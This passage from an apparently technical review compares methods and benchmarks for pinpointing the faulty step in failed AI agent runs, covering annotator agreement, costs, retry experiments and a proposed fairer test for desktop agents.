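Most of these test sets allow only one step per run to be labeled faulty. Yeh and colleagues object that several mistakes often cause a failure together, so correcting any one of them might not rescue the run. They also point out that annotators can't rerun the task to check whether a correction would have worked. They therefore label every step that was wrong when taken, that the agent never corrected, and that contributed to the failure.

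Marking several steps avoids an arbitrary choice of one, but it makes a method more likely to hit a marked step by chance. It also requires harder judgements. When three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* classified local mistakes as repaired, persistent or harmless, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.38.

Disagreement between people limits how high a score can meaningfully go. *TRAJDEBUG* had three annotators label 110 coding runs and discarded the 24 in which no two of them chose the same step. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the discarded runs lowers this to about 52%. TRAJDEBUG's score of 24.4% is far below both figures, so unclear labels are not the main reason for its low score on coding runs. But about a fifth of real coding failures may have no single step that people can agree on, and the benchmark leaves those out.

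Even this agreement may be too high, because the annotators saw suggestions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are also scored in the single-prompt tests. Gemini's suggestion matched the final label in 77% of the customer-service runs. Gemini also had the best single-prompt score on those runs, although in that test it was not told which requirements the agent had failed to meet, as it had been when making suggestions. Gemini may be good at this task, but the labels may also be biased towards its interpretation of the runs.

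The Who&When annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, so that dataset has no comparable figure. But if Wang, Wen and colleagues traced their 88 runs correctly, even a perfect detector of earliest faults would score only about 45% on the published labels.

### From text logs to screens

All the comparisons above use text logs, and the rankings differ even from one set of text logs to another. With GPT-5, ErrorProbe was the best of the prompting methods on Who&When's short logs but fourth of six on the long ones. Binary search with Qwen3.5-9B found 59.9% of the faulty steps in CORRECT-Error, close to SOAP's 61.8%, but only 2.7% in Who&When's short logs. There is little reason to expect the rankings to hold for desktop screenshots, which differ from text logs much more than these logs differ from each other.

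Some gains depend on having multiple agents. Bakish and colleagues' weaker models improved most when the log grouped consecutive steps by the same agent. A desktop run usually has only one agent, so grouping steps this way would put the whole run in a single group. Any method would also score 100% on identifying the responsible agent, the measure on which methods often look best.

The methods that read a model's internal activity could work on screenshots if the model accepts images, but we can't tell from text logs whether that activity would register a highlight on the wrong chart type. The CUADebugger results come from desktop runs, but the only comparison is with a single prompt.

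### What a diagnosis costs

A single prompt takes one model call, while TRAJDEBUG, going by its description, makes two calls per step, one to shorten the log and one to look for errors. It then makes one call to group the errors, one for each group and one for the final choice. The 49-step airline example, with nine groups, would take about 110 calls. Given how close Gemini came, a developer might do better to spend that money on one call to a stronger model. Bakish and colleagues also say that their graphs use more tokens than reading the raw log, and recommend them where a reliable diagnosis is worth the cost.

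Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues timed several methods with the same 9-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Reading a whole log took about 2 seconds, ErrorProbe took about 6, and CHIEF took about 24. SOAP took 0.4 seconds on short logs and 0.8 on long ones. The SOAP timing covers one pass through the model, but in the method's description, the model rereads the log for each step, so long runs may take longer.

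Yeh and colleagues report that OAT is 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting. They exclude the time needed to extract the model's internal activity because, they argue, an agent produces it anyway while working. But developers who use a closed model have to run a second model to get this activity. With extraction time included, OAT takes about one second per run on two GPUs and is 4 to 35 times faster than prompting. GPT-5 took about 40 seconds and wrote about 3,000 tokens per diagnosis.

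None of these timings includes images. A 50-step desktop run has about 50 screenshots, so including them could substantially change both the timings and the differences between methods.

### Matching the label and repairing the run

*TRAJDEBUG* also tested whether its diagnoses help an agent. GLM-5.1 failed 57 of 264 customer-service and coding tasks, then retried them with written feedback. It completed 28 of the 57 with feedback from TRAJDEBUG, 24 with feedback from a single prompt to the same diagnosing model, and 20 after general self-reflection.

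The researchers conclude that more accurate diagnoses give more useful feedback. That may be true, but four tasks are weak evidence for it. They also didn't test retries without feedback, so some of the successes in every group could be due to luck.

A second test is more convincing because it measures whether feedback helps the agent on new tasks. Feedback that does so is useful even if it misidentifies the step that caused an earlier failure. The researchers collected feedback from failures on a third of the tasks and gave all of it to the agent for the other 176. The agent completed 138 of these without feedback, 148 with TRAJDEBUG's feedback, and only 140 with either of the alternatives.

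The *CUADebug* reruns suggested that a method can be worse at identifying the exact step where an agent went wrong and still be the better choice for a developer who wants the agent to retry its failures. Identifying the exact step matters more if the developer wants to fix the underlying fault.

### A fair comparison for desktop agents

A fairer test would need these features:

- Every method diagnoses the same failed runs with the same model and the same trace, including all the screenshots. Either all of them see the correct answer or none do.
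- The researchers fix the numbering in advance and count only steps that the agent took. They give every method the same labelled runs for tuning, separate from the test runs.
- At least three people label each run without seeing a model's suggestion, and runs on which they disagree stay in the set.
- The results include a random guess, the longest step and a single prompt as baselines, along with the calls, tokens and images each method used.
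- For a sample of runs, the researchers replay the run with the named step corrected, with no correction, and with an equally detailed correction to some other step.

With several labels per run, a method's score could be the share of annotators who chose the same step. If two people marked step 21 in the chart run and one marked step 9, a method that named step 21 would score two thirds of a point. The highest possible score for *TRAJDEBUG*'s coding runs would then be about 83% on the 86 that the team kept and 72% on all 110.

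The test would also need around 650 runs to measure the difference between two methods to within five percentage points, if each method finds about 30% of faulty steps and the two sets of results are treated as independent. Comparing the methods on each run would reduce that number, but probably not to 58, the number of long logs in Who&When.
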